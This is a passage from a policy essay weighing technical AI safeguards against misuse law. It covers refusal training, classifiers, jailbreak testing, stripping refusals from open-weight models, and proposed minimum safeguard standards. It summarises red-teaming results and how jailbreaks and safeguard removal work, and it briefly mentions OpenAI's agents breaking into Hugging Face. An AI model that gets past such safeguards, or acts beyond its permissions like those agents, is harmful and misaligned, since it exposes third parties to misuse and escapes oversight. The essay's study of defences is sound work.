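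Suppose a novice needs 200 answers from the model and could collect 10 a day without safeguards, which takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 80 as they would have had on day 20. If only a quarter of the people willing to spend 20 days would spend 80, the other three quarters give up, even though a persistent person can still get every answer. Clymer and colleagues estimate the added time by paying skilled testers to attack the safeguards.

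Their developer tests the model before release, keeps testing it afterwards, and corrects any dangerous weakness within a month, restricting access if necessary. In one simulation with illustrative numbers, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk above the acceptable level, so a month was fast enough. They acknowledge that the simulation is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and that the argument is hard to make where an attacker needs only a few answers or can do the damage in days. The argument also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it does not apply to state-backed hacking teams.

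The safety case also depends on the developer keeping its safeguards in place for as long as the model is available. The main evidence for this premise is the developer's own commitments, which a company under financial pressure could abandon. A legal duty to keep the safeguards would make the premise much more secure, so regulation could strengthen even the best technical argument for safeguards.

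### Models that nobody can supervise

The case for built-in safeguards is strongest where laws are hard to enforce. A law against removing safeguards from a model on a private computer would be very hard to enforce, but a safeguard in the model's weights is at least present on that computer. The UK AI Security Institute rates careful selection of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, partly because models trained on filtered data have resisted adversarial fine-tuning much better than models with protections added later.

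Shah and colleagues set a demanding ideal for removing an ability, which is that restoring it should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. They argue that falling short of this can still reduce risk, because any increase in the effort required helps, particularly for closed models. With an open-weight model, once one skilled person has restored an ability, that person can publish the altered copy for anyone to download. The case for built-in safeguards would fail if even a few people willing to share their work could easily restore dangerous abilities. It also depends on developers choosing to filter their data.

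### Buying time for other defences

A more modest version of the view is that safeguards only delay misuse, since they will eventually fail or unprotected models will catch up. Its proponents still think safeguards are worth having because the delay gives defenders time to repair software, screen orders for dangerous DNA or pass a law.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models shows how this can work. At first the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient and gave access to only a handful of organisations, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses before most attackers had anything comparable. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI puts more emphasis on wide access. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks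 is narrowing, OpenAI says*, the company wants to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt, and opposes limiting such systems to a small group of approved partners.

The delay that safeguards provide is useful only if defenders use it to prepare. Suppose an equally capable model without safeguards will appear in nine months. A bank that can repair its systems in three months will be ready, but a hospital that needs eighteen months will be exposed for nine. Evidence that defenders were no better prepared at the end of the delay would refute the argument for buying time, even if the safeguards had worked perfectly. The argument looks stronger in cybersecurity, where AI can help with the repairs, than in biology, where preparation may involve laboratories, vaccines and hospital beds.

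### Who thinks safeguards can replace law

None of the leading developers appears to believe that technical safeguards can fully substitute for regulation. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic objected to how the government had acted but supported giving it the power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by statute. On 30 June the company added that common rules for frontier developers "should be codified in strong regulation". Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all want outside testing of frontier models before release.

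Proponents of this view disagree about how many of these safeguards should be compulsory. Google's *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) proposes an industry-backed body under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. Some opponents of heavy regulation rely on something other than engineering. Steidler, in *The Many AI Guardrails We Already Have and the Best Way Forward*, expects the threat of lawsuits to keep developers careful, but still favours new federal legislation.

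David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, may come closest to arguing that safeguards can fully substitute for regulation. The Next Web reports that Sacks has proposed a voluntary body modelled on the one that rates American films, and has argued that the film industry's standards prevented more intrusive government action. But even this plan would need a private institution to set the standards. The claim that safeguards alone could replace misuse law would be harder still to defend, since they cannot compensate a victim.

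## The view that misuse has to be stopped outside the model

The case for safeguards assumes that developers can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think developers can't do this for most kinds of misuse. In March 2024 they argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that the main defences belong wherever attackers use a model's output.

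### The argument from missing context

Whether an output does harm usually depends on who uses it, on whom and for what purpose. The model has only the text it receives, and a person planning harm can leave out the purpose or divide the job into tasks that each look harmless. Better training cannot supply the missing information, so the model cannot refuse these tasks to criminals without also refusing everybody who wants the same thing for honest reasons.

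This problem would remain even if developers prevented every jailbreak. Disinformation is one example. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a model for an accurate summary of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a phishing attack in which the attacker scans social media, picks out targets, writes to them and then uses stolen passwords to enter their accounts. The essay argues that none of these tasks is inherently malicious and that only the attacker's own software contains the plan connecting them. This is convincing for the first three tasks, but using stolen passwords is suspicious by itself. The argument is also weaker for AI agents, which can carry out a whole attack,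 because an attacker who gives one agent the entire job also gives it the context. To hide the context, the attacker has to divide the work and supervise it, which loses some of the benefit of automation.

### An email with two possible senders

A manager might send her team a routine email saying that a project is due tonight and asking them to open the attached schedule. A stranger posing as the manager could start a break-in by sending the same text with a malicious file attached. In both cases, the model that drafts the email never receives the attachment.

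Suppose a model gets a million requests for such emails, 1,000 of them from fraudsters. If the requests all look alike, a filter that blocks half of the fraudsters will also block half of everyone else. Even if there were some clues to tell them apart, a filter that blocked 50% of the fraudsters and only 1% of the honest users would stop 500 fraudsters and 9,990 honest people. About 95% of the people it blocked would have done nothing wrong, and the fraudsters could still write their emails by hand.

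The recipient's email provider has much more information, because it can examine the attachment, check where a link leads and notice that thousands of other people have received the same message. Narayanan and Kapoor consider email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses the best defences against phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. These defences work just as well against emails from an open-weight model that has no safeguards.

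Hosts can also monitor accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to compare an account's history with a past attack than to build safety into the model. They propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. Their argument therefore counts against refusal training and classifiers that judge one exchange at a time, but not against account monitoring. However, they oppose giving the model more of a user's personal data so that it can judge intent, because that would create new opportunities for data theft.

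### When the request is enough

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed a few exceptions, so the disagreement is about how many there are. For example, they think it is important that models refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

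A rough way to decide is to compare the expected benefit of refusing with its expected cost. Refusal is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the probability that the person asking intends harm, *H* is the average harm that refusing such a person prevents, and *C* is the cost of refusing an honest person. The table applies this to two requests, using invented figures.

| Request | *p* | *H* | *C* | Expected benefit of refusing | Expected cost of refusing |
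|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive work email | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $1 | $0.10 | about $1 |
| Detailed help making a pathogen spread more easily | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $500 | $1,000 | about $500 |

The model should write the email and refuse to help with the pathogen, even though the person asking about the pathogen is less likely to intend harm. The possible harm from the pathogen is so large that the model can make the right decision without knowing who is asking.

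Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning in at least one case, which concedes a good part of O'Keefe's point. They originally listed nonconsensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, then withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented. They still think that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, because users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write any emails.

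The remaining dispute is mostly about the size of *H*, which counts only the harm that a refusal prevents. If a would-be terrorist can find the same information online, *H* is small. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about pathogens. They say that the difficult parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result, and that most questions along the way would concern ordinary synthetic biology.

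This argument has become less persuasive as models have improved. Eric Rescorla, an internet security specialist, points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that the laboratory techniques for chemical and biological weapons can be difficult and can endanger the person using them. He cites some evidence that models can outperform experts at answering questions about biological lab technique. A model that can explain why an experiment failed may be much more useful than a published paper.

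O'Keefe therefore seems right about a narrow body of knowledge that is very dangerous and has few legitimate uses. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about general skills such as writing, programming and routine laboratory work. Finding software flaws is also a general skill, since defenders need it as much as attackers do. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (2026) that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

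### Defences at the point of harm

If models cannot recognise most misuse, somebody has to stop it later. Banks already use automated systems that flag suspicious payments within milliseconds, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025). They examine the payment, so it doesn't matter how well the fraudster writes. They may not help when the victim willingly makes an ordinary-looking payment. Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 after hearing a deepfake of her daughter claim to be in legal trouble. Rescorla recommends better ways to verify who is calling but expects no complete solution, because this kind of fraud already worked without AI.

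Biological attacks offer more chances to intervene because they require physical materials. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They also suggest asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these controls. Rescorla independently reaches much the same conclusion, because people building such weapons are unlikely to obey restrictions on models. Controls on materials would also catch a terrorist who learned from a textbook instead of an AI model.

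In cybersecurity, the main defence is to fix software before attackers can exploit it. AI can help by finding flaws, and Rescorla suggests also using it to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent some common errors. The priorities would be critical systems such as hospitals and power grids, and widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it.

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and partner companies used the Mythos Preview model to look for software flaws, was an early test of this approach. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026), scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic had confirmed 1,587 of them as real and serious, and had reported about 530 to the software's maintainers. By 22 May, the maintainers had fixed only 75 of those reported (14%), and several had asked Anthropic to slow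 down. That share has probably risen since, because the count came less than two months after Anthropic announced the model. Still, the early count suggests that AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

### Rules on use

Many people who favour downstream defences also want the law to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued for this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). If somebody commits a crime with a general-purpose tool, the law normally punishes that person and leaves the toolmaker alone unless the toolmaker was negligent. Howard would require organisations to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks and audits for the riskiest connections. He concedes that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but argues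 that it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer rules on use, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers. They cite the self-driving car company Cruise, which fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. This is good evidence that rules on use can make companies careful, but weaker evidence about misuse, because fraudsters don't have a licence that regulators could take away.

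Unlike Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to share the cost. They argue that downstream defences impose large costs on everyone else, so developers who profit from beneficial uses have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of harmful ones. They acknowledge that the law has no way to make them do so. For now, a hospital that needs better security because attackers have AI has to pay for it itself.

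Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by connecting it to tools and files. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face emphasised what permissions an agent receives and whether it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect. These controls can stop an employee from using a company's agent to steal company files, but they do little about a criminal who runs a private agent and sets its permissions. Potential victims therefore still need good access controls.

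### Concentrated power

Some defenders of open-weight models think that restricting them would be dangerous as well as ineffective. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a rule demanding safe models would confine the public to limited services such as ChatGPT, while the companies that built the models kept full access. If AI became extremely powerful, those companies could become more powerful than any state, and others would have a strong incentive to steal the models or bribe someone for access. Howard would rather give everyone access and rely on most people's desire to protect themselves and others.

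Like Hall, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries about leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. He also doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. An open letter in favour of open weights gathered more than 200 signatories in 2026, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. OpenAI and Google signed it, but Anthropic did not. Jensen Huang promoted the letter, and Nvidia, which he runs, sells the chips that many open models run on.

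Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that enforcing limits on access would expand the government's power, leading to licences for models and then to controls on research. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also warn that a defence with one chokepoint fails completely if a model leaks or a technical breakthrough makes training cheap.

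The point about chokepoints seems stronger to me than Howard's prediction, which depends on how powerful AI becomes and on whether open release spreads that power.

Publishing a model does not by itself spread power very far, because the most capable models need specialised hardware and a company with large data centres can run far more copies than a university can. People who worry about concentrated power can consistently support publishing most models and withholding the few that could help somebody make a pathogen.

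Open release helps some defenders. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that it gives them the same kind of abilities that attackers can get. But O'Keefe argued in a second post of May 2024, listed on the blog Jural Networks, that wide access to a technology can increase risk even if the technology favours defence. For example, large banks might adopt the new tools immediately while small hospitals do not, so criminals attack the hospitals. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, so evidence from cybersecurity may not apply to biology.

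### Harms too large or too fast

The main objection to relying on downstream defences is that some attacks are so destructive that the defences cannot be allowed to fail even once. An email filter that misses one fraudulent message in a thousand works well, but a DNA screening system that misses one dangerous order in a thousand might allow a pandemic. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of this objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that advanced AI could make massive attacks much easier, that terrorists would attempt them, and that society is not ready to prevent them reliably.

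Toner nevertheless thinks permanently restricting access would fail. Although training the best model keeps getting more expensive, reproducing any given ability quickly gets cheaper. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip in a couple of years. A government trying to keep that ability from terrorists would have to watch a growing number of people, with less and less success.

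Toner's alternative is a version of the argument for buying time. She supports delaying open release to lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when a dangerous ability first appears in a leading model and when it spreads to everyone. She also admits the plan could fail if AI advances too quickly or the necessary changes prove too hard.

The buffer now appears to last months. In May 2026 Amodei put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But general benchmarks can exaggerate how close such a model is to the frontier in hacking. Aspen Digital reports that British and American government testers found Kimi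 K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models on preliminary cyber tests. The British testers had put an earlier Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the frontier.

Many software flaws can be repaired within a few months. The median time to fully resolve a flaw in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is 43 days, up from 32, also according to Aspen Digital. But attackers now begin exploiting a flaw less than a day after its disclosure, on average. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk and that the transition will not be smooth by default, but argue that restricting models would gain only a few months, so the urgent task is to prepare.

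Biological defences will probably take longer to put in place than software repairs, and Toner thought in April 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun. More than a year later, Kapoor and Narayanan called the US government's efforts on resilience underwhelming. They explain that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Defences outside the model therefore still need law. A DNA supplier that pays to screen every order can lose business to one that does not, just as an AI developer that runs an expensive classifier can lose business to a competitor without one.

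## The view that safeguards need law behind them

Some people accept that good safeguards can prevent a lot of misuse but doubt that competing companies will all install and keep them. They want the law to set minimum safeguards for every developer. Their argument starts from the fact that someone who wants to misuse AI can choose between models.

### The weakest link

Suppose that *n* models can all help with the same crime, and that getting past the safeguards on model *i* costs *cᵢ* in money, time and skill. A misuser who knows these costs and can reach every model will pick the cheapest, so the level of protection is

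*P* = min(*c*₁, …, *cₙ*)

Suppose three hypothetical models cost $20,000, $5,000 and $100 to misuse. The overall protection is $100, because an attacker can choose the cheapest model. If the most careful developer spends a year doubling its model's cost of misuse to $40,000, the protection is still $100. If the least careful developer raises its model's cost to $5,000, protection rises fiftyfold, but raising it further would achieve nothing unless the second developer did the same. A rule requiring every model to cost at least $5,000 to misuse would have the same effect, and the most careful developer would not have to change anything.

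Once somebody has published a copy of an open-weight model without refusals, getting around the model's refusal training may take almost no effort. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that refusal training therefore offers little or no defence in such cases.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI safeguards, makes a similar argument about hosted models. According to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models available. Among the four leading models FAR.AI tested, the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold.

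The formula applies only to models capable enough for the intended misuse. If the most careful developer's model is far more capable than the rest, the misuser has to get past its safeguards or attempt a less serious crime.

| Models able to help with the attack | Protection |
|---|---|
| Only the $20,000 model | $20,000 |
| The $20,000 and $5,000 models | $5,000 |
| All three | $100 |

One careful developer can therefore make a large difference while it leads, and in hacking the lead has been substantial. The British and American government testers' *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best comparison models did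 so on an average of 20 tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the result compares the models' abilities, not what the public could obtain. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The American companies' classifiers therefore probably added little protection against attacks within K3's ability, but they mattered much more for attacks on V8.

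The formula also assumes that misusers will try another model when one refuses. Someone who asks their usual chatbot for help with a fraud may give up when it refuses, even if a model with weaker safeguards is easy to reach. A careful developer with hundreds of millions of users will stop some of these people whatever its competitors do.

### Why a developer might drop a safeguard

A developer pays for its safeguards, partly by losing customers when they block legitimate requests, but much of the harm they prevent would have fallen on third parties. Suppose that two developers offer equally capable models, and that a classifier would cost each of them $30 million a year, including lost business. If both run classifiers, they prevent $200 million of harm. If only one does, most misusers switch to the other model, and the classifier prevents only $20 million of harm. Suppose also that lawsuits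 and bad publicity make each developer bear 5% of the cost of the harm people do with its model.

If one developer drops its classifier while the other keeps its own, people do an extra $180 million of harm. The developer that dropped it bears $9 million of this and saves $30 million, for a net gain of $21 million. Self-interest would make it keep the classifier only if it bore at least a sixth of the harm.

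Good intentions don't fully solve the problem. Once its rival has dropped out, a company that cared only about the public would have to spend $30 million to prevent $20 million of harm. Together, the two companies could have spent $60 million to prevent $200 million of harm. This may be one reason developers that already run expensive classifiers ask for rules that bind everybody.

The record of voluntary commitments gives the argument some support. Twenty companies have agreed to publish policies on severe risks from their models, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so. Companies can also loosen a policy when it becomes inconvenient. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic excluded many insiders from the attackers its security standard had to withstand, just before it was required to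 meet that standard. The standard concerns theft of model weights, which matters for misuse because a thief could run a stolen model without any classifiers.

Another problem is that developers may judge a release by comparing it with what is already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing. The company trained a version to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published the original. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A test like OpenAI's gets easier to pass whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model. Each developer could truthfully say that it had added almost nothing to the risk, even as the total risk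 kept rising.

Outsiders have trouble getting weak safeguards fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a researcher who finds a jailbreak usually reports it to the company with the most reason to play it down. Confidentiality agreements can prevent the researcher from publishing it, and the testing itself may break the company's terms of use.

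On the other hand, some companies have invested heavily in safeguards that no US law requires. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it attributes this to more than a year of work on layered defences. Reputation or conscience has evidently been enough to motivate some developers so far, but the weakest-link argument still holds if neither is enough to motivate just one capable competitor.

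### Turning safeguards into duties

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is probably the most specific proposal for what the minimum should be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard as requiring a developer to have "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" against a listed set of common jailbreak techniques and their combinations. No known or easily discovered jailbreak of these kinds should reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The list omits more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

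Developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use. A model that fails therefore has weaknesses its developer could have fixed with known methods. Whether the developer could have done so is close to what a court might ask in a negligence case. A model that passes may still be insecure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This would be easier than passing a general law, but it wouldn't cover developers that don't want government customers.

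The standard would need more accurate scoring before a regulator could use it to impose fines. FAR.AI used an automated evaluator to decide whether each jailbreak had worked, and in biology it missed 33% of the successes that human reviewers identified. Timm and colleagues say these errors don't affect the comparison between models, but a developer close to the pass mark could pass because of them.

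The standard may also miss help with planning an attack. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. Two of these chatbots come from the developers that did best in FAR.AI's tests.

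*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, proposes safeguard requirements that get stricter as models become more useful for biological attacks. Developers would report how well their safeguards work on shared benchmarks and how often they block harmless prompts. They would report this for each major way they offer a model, because its safeguards may be weaker on one platform than on another. Vetted scientists could get access with fewer restrictions and more oversight. This graduated approach seems a better basis for law than a single pass mark, but regulators would have to measure how much a model helps with biology, which is difficult.

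Open-weight models need a different kind of rule because people can modify them after release. *Beyond the binary*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a defined danger threshold but was valuable for science, only credentialed researchers could download it, after applying for access as they do for medical data in the UK Biobank. Others might use it in a sandbox without receiving the weights. CFG accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to release in any of these ways.

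CFG acknowledges that such access schemes cost money to run. A more serious problem is that one approved researcher could leak the weights, and anyone could then use them. These access controls would therefore need to be stricter than those for most medical databases.

*Safety standards*, an earlier proposal, shows how thresholds could work as law. A system with a given dangerous capability would have to undergo specified safety checks before deployment. If a developer skipped the checks and its system later turned out to have the capability, a regulator could fine the developer. Developers would have a reason to look for dangerous capabilities they might prefer not to find. But a fine cannot retrieve published weights, so for open-weight models it would have to be large enough to make developers check before release.

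Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, argues in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that any developer planning to publish a frontier model's weights should first try to remove the model's safeguards and publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, the developer should consider a restricted release or none. Hadley knows of no major open-weight release with a published tampering test of this kind. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss came close, but it mainly examined how dangerous the modified model would be rather than how hard the safeguards were to remove. A regulator would want to know both, since a model with little knowledge of weapons may be safe to publish even if its refusals are easy to remove.

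Hadley would extend duties to model repositories and to companies that run open-weight models for customers. Those companies could check who is running altered models at scale. This would do little about small models that run on a laptop, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is too large for home hardware, so most people who wanted to misuse it would need somebody else's computers.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

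In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to work out what caused it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, applies this method to a terrorist attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. It examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

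In a hypothetical case, a terrorist takes advantage of three mistakes at once: a developer published a model without testing whether its refusals were easy to remove, a repository hosted an altered copy and ignored complaints, and a government never required DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

Better practice at any of these stages might have prevented the attack. The terrorist needs only one weak model but also has to complete every later step, so the attack costs min(*c*₁, …, *cₙ*) + *d*, where *d* is the cost of everything else. With the three invented models above, that is $100 + *d*. If DNA screening raised *d* from $1,000 to $50,000, it would protect far more than the careful developer could by improving its own model. The weakest-link argument therefore supports regulating laboratories and distributors as well as developers.

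Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he expects a major event to involve biological, chemical or cyber means, and to come from either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. The paper counts an event as major if it passes the casualty or damage thresholds in California's SB 53.

If a terrorist used a well-protected closed model, the prediction about models would be wrong, and so would the idea that careless developers are the main danger. But after an attack, people would be tempted to call any model's safeguards poor because they had failed. The prediction can be tested only if somebody defines "poorly safeguarded" beforehand, perhaps as failing the Minimal Standard.

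Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change terrorism much. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) that many of the feared threats are still hypothetical and that terrorists tend to prefer cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, CSIS likewise expects the effect to be cumulative, not revolutionary. Hadley accepts most of the reasoning about terrorists' preferences but thinks an open-weight model without safeguards suits those preferences very well, because it is cheap to use and no company can monitor or withdraw it. That seems right for help with planning and propaganda but is less convincing for biological weapons, because the attacker still has to do laboratory work that is neither cheap nor reliable.

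### Objections to compulsory standards

One objection is that the law could lock in weak methods. If a statute required a particular kind of classifier, developers might keep using it long after attackers had learned to get past it. Even a list of attacks can cause this problem, because a developer could prepare its model for those attacks and neglect others. FAR.AI intends to keep revising its standard, but legislatures rarely keep revising their laws. CFG admits that formal international standards also change slowly compared with AI.

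A legislature could require models to withstand attacks that are easy to find and let a regulator update the list of those attacks. Developers would then know less about what the law will require next year, which is close to Governor Hochul's complaint about New York's original bill. No wording avoids both this uncertainty and an outdated list, but the outdated list seems worse because attacks on AI models change quickly.

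Waiting to regulate may produce worse rules. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation, including compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models. It says these rules could hold back American developers and benefit China. Özcan and colleagues fear that a single serious misuse could end open release. People who dislike regulation may therefore have a reason to accept a modest standard now.

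Compulsory safeguards could also favour established companies. A programme that costs $10 million a year takes 1% of the revenue of a company earning $1 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $20 million. Strict limits on open release would add to the concentration of power that Howard fears. Even Casper, who warns that terrorists could use open models, says in a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that these models spread power.

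The usual way to spare small companies the cost of compliance is to exempt them, as the American state laws largely do. But if an exempt company's model is as capable as the leading ones, people who want to misuse AI will use that model, and everyone will be only as protected as its safeguards allow. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this and still exempt most small companies, since most don't build models that could help somebody make a pathogen. The few that do would have to pay for compliance, perhaps with public help for testing.

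The objection that rules would push people towards unregulated models is the hardest to answer. If the law makes American hosts refuse more requests, honest security researchers may move to foreign open-weight models along with the criminals, and no host will be watching either group. A law can make misuse harder only on models within its reach, and the easiest model to misuse may be outside it.

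This objection has less force while the regulated models are clearly ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap in hacking ability between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and compulsory safeguards would help stop leading developers from wasting it. Once an open-weight model catches up, a rule for developers in one country does much less. The United States could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, but it could require American cloud companies to check customers who run altered copies. Customers those companies turned away could still look for a host in a country with no such rule.

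## How well refusals and classifiers hold on hosted models

In published tests, the best-protected hosted models withstand most common jailbreaks. Skilled testers can usually still get past them, sometimes within a working day.

### How refusal training works

A model trained only to predict text will continue a request for a poison recipe as readily as one for a soup recipe. Refusal training usually changes this in two stages. The first raises the probability of the developer's sample answers, such as a recipe for the soup and a refusal for the poison.

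In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and learns from scores. People, or another AI system, compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model can then score millions of new answers automatically. In a common version, the developer adjusts the model to maximise

*E*[*h*(*x*, *y*) + *λs*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

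Here *x* is a request and *y* is the model's answer. The score *h* measures how helpful the answer is, *s* measures how harmless it is, and *λ* sets how much harmlessness counts. *E* is the average over the training requests and the model's answers to them. *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to each possible answer, and *π*₀ is the probability that the model gave at the end of the first stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ, and is zero if they give every answer the same probability. *β* sets the penalty for that difference.

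The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. Without it, the model might learn to write strange answers that score well but that nobody wants. If *λ* is too high, the model refuses harmless requests.

The formula has an exact solution. For each request, the ideal model's probability of giving an answer is the old model's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's combined score, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Suppose the old model gave out the poison recipe half the time and refused the other half, a refusal scores 5 points more than the recipe, and *β* is 1. The new model then gives out the recipe about 0.7% of the time. With a 10-point gap, it would do so about once in 22,000 times, and no finite gap would bring the probability to zero.

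In practice, training only approximates this solution, most closely for requests like those in the training set. A jailbreak is in effect a request for which training did not lower the probability of a harmful response enough.

The training formula doesn't reward the model for forgetting dangerous knowledge. The facts behind a poison recipe also help the model answer a toxicologist, which earns points for helpfulness, so forgetting them could lower its score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives some evidence that the ability remains after training. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found, with the systems that would have blocked it switched off. The model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

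Refusal training alone has been a weak defence against jailbreaks. Anthropic's researchers built a large set of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using only prompts that worked on a model with no refusal training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the refusal-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them.

### How classifiers and account monitoring work

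Developers add classifiers because a separate system can look only for harm. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A model without refusal training writes sample requests and answers for each category. The researchers create more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the labelled results.

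The input classifier scores the request. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the host stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

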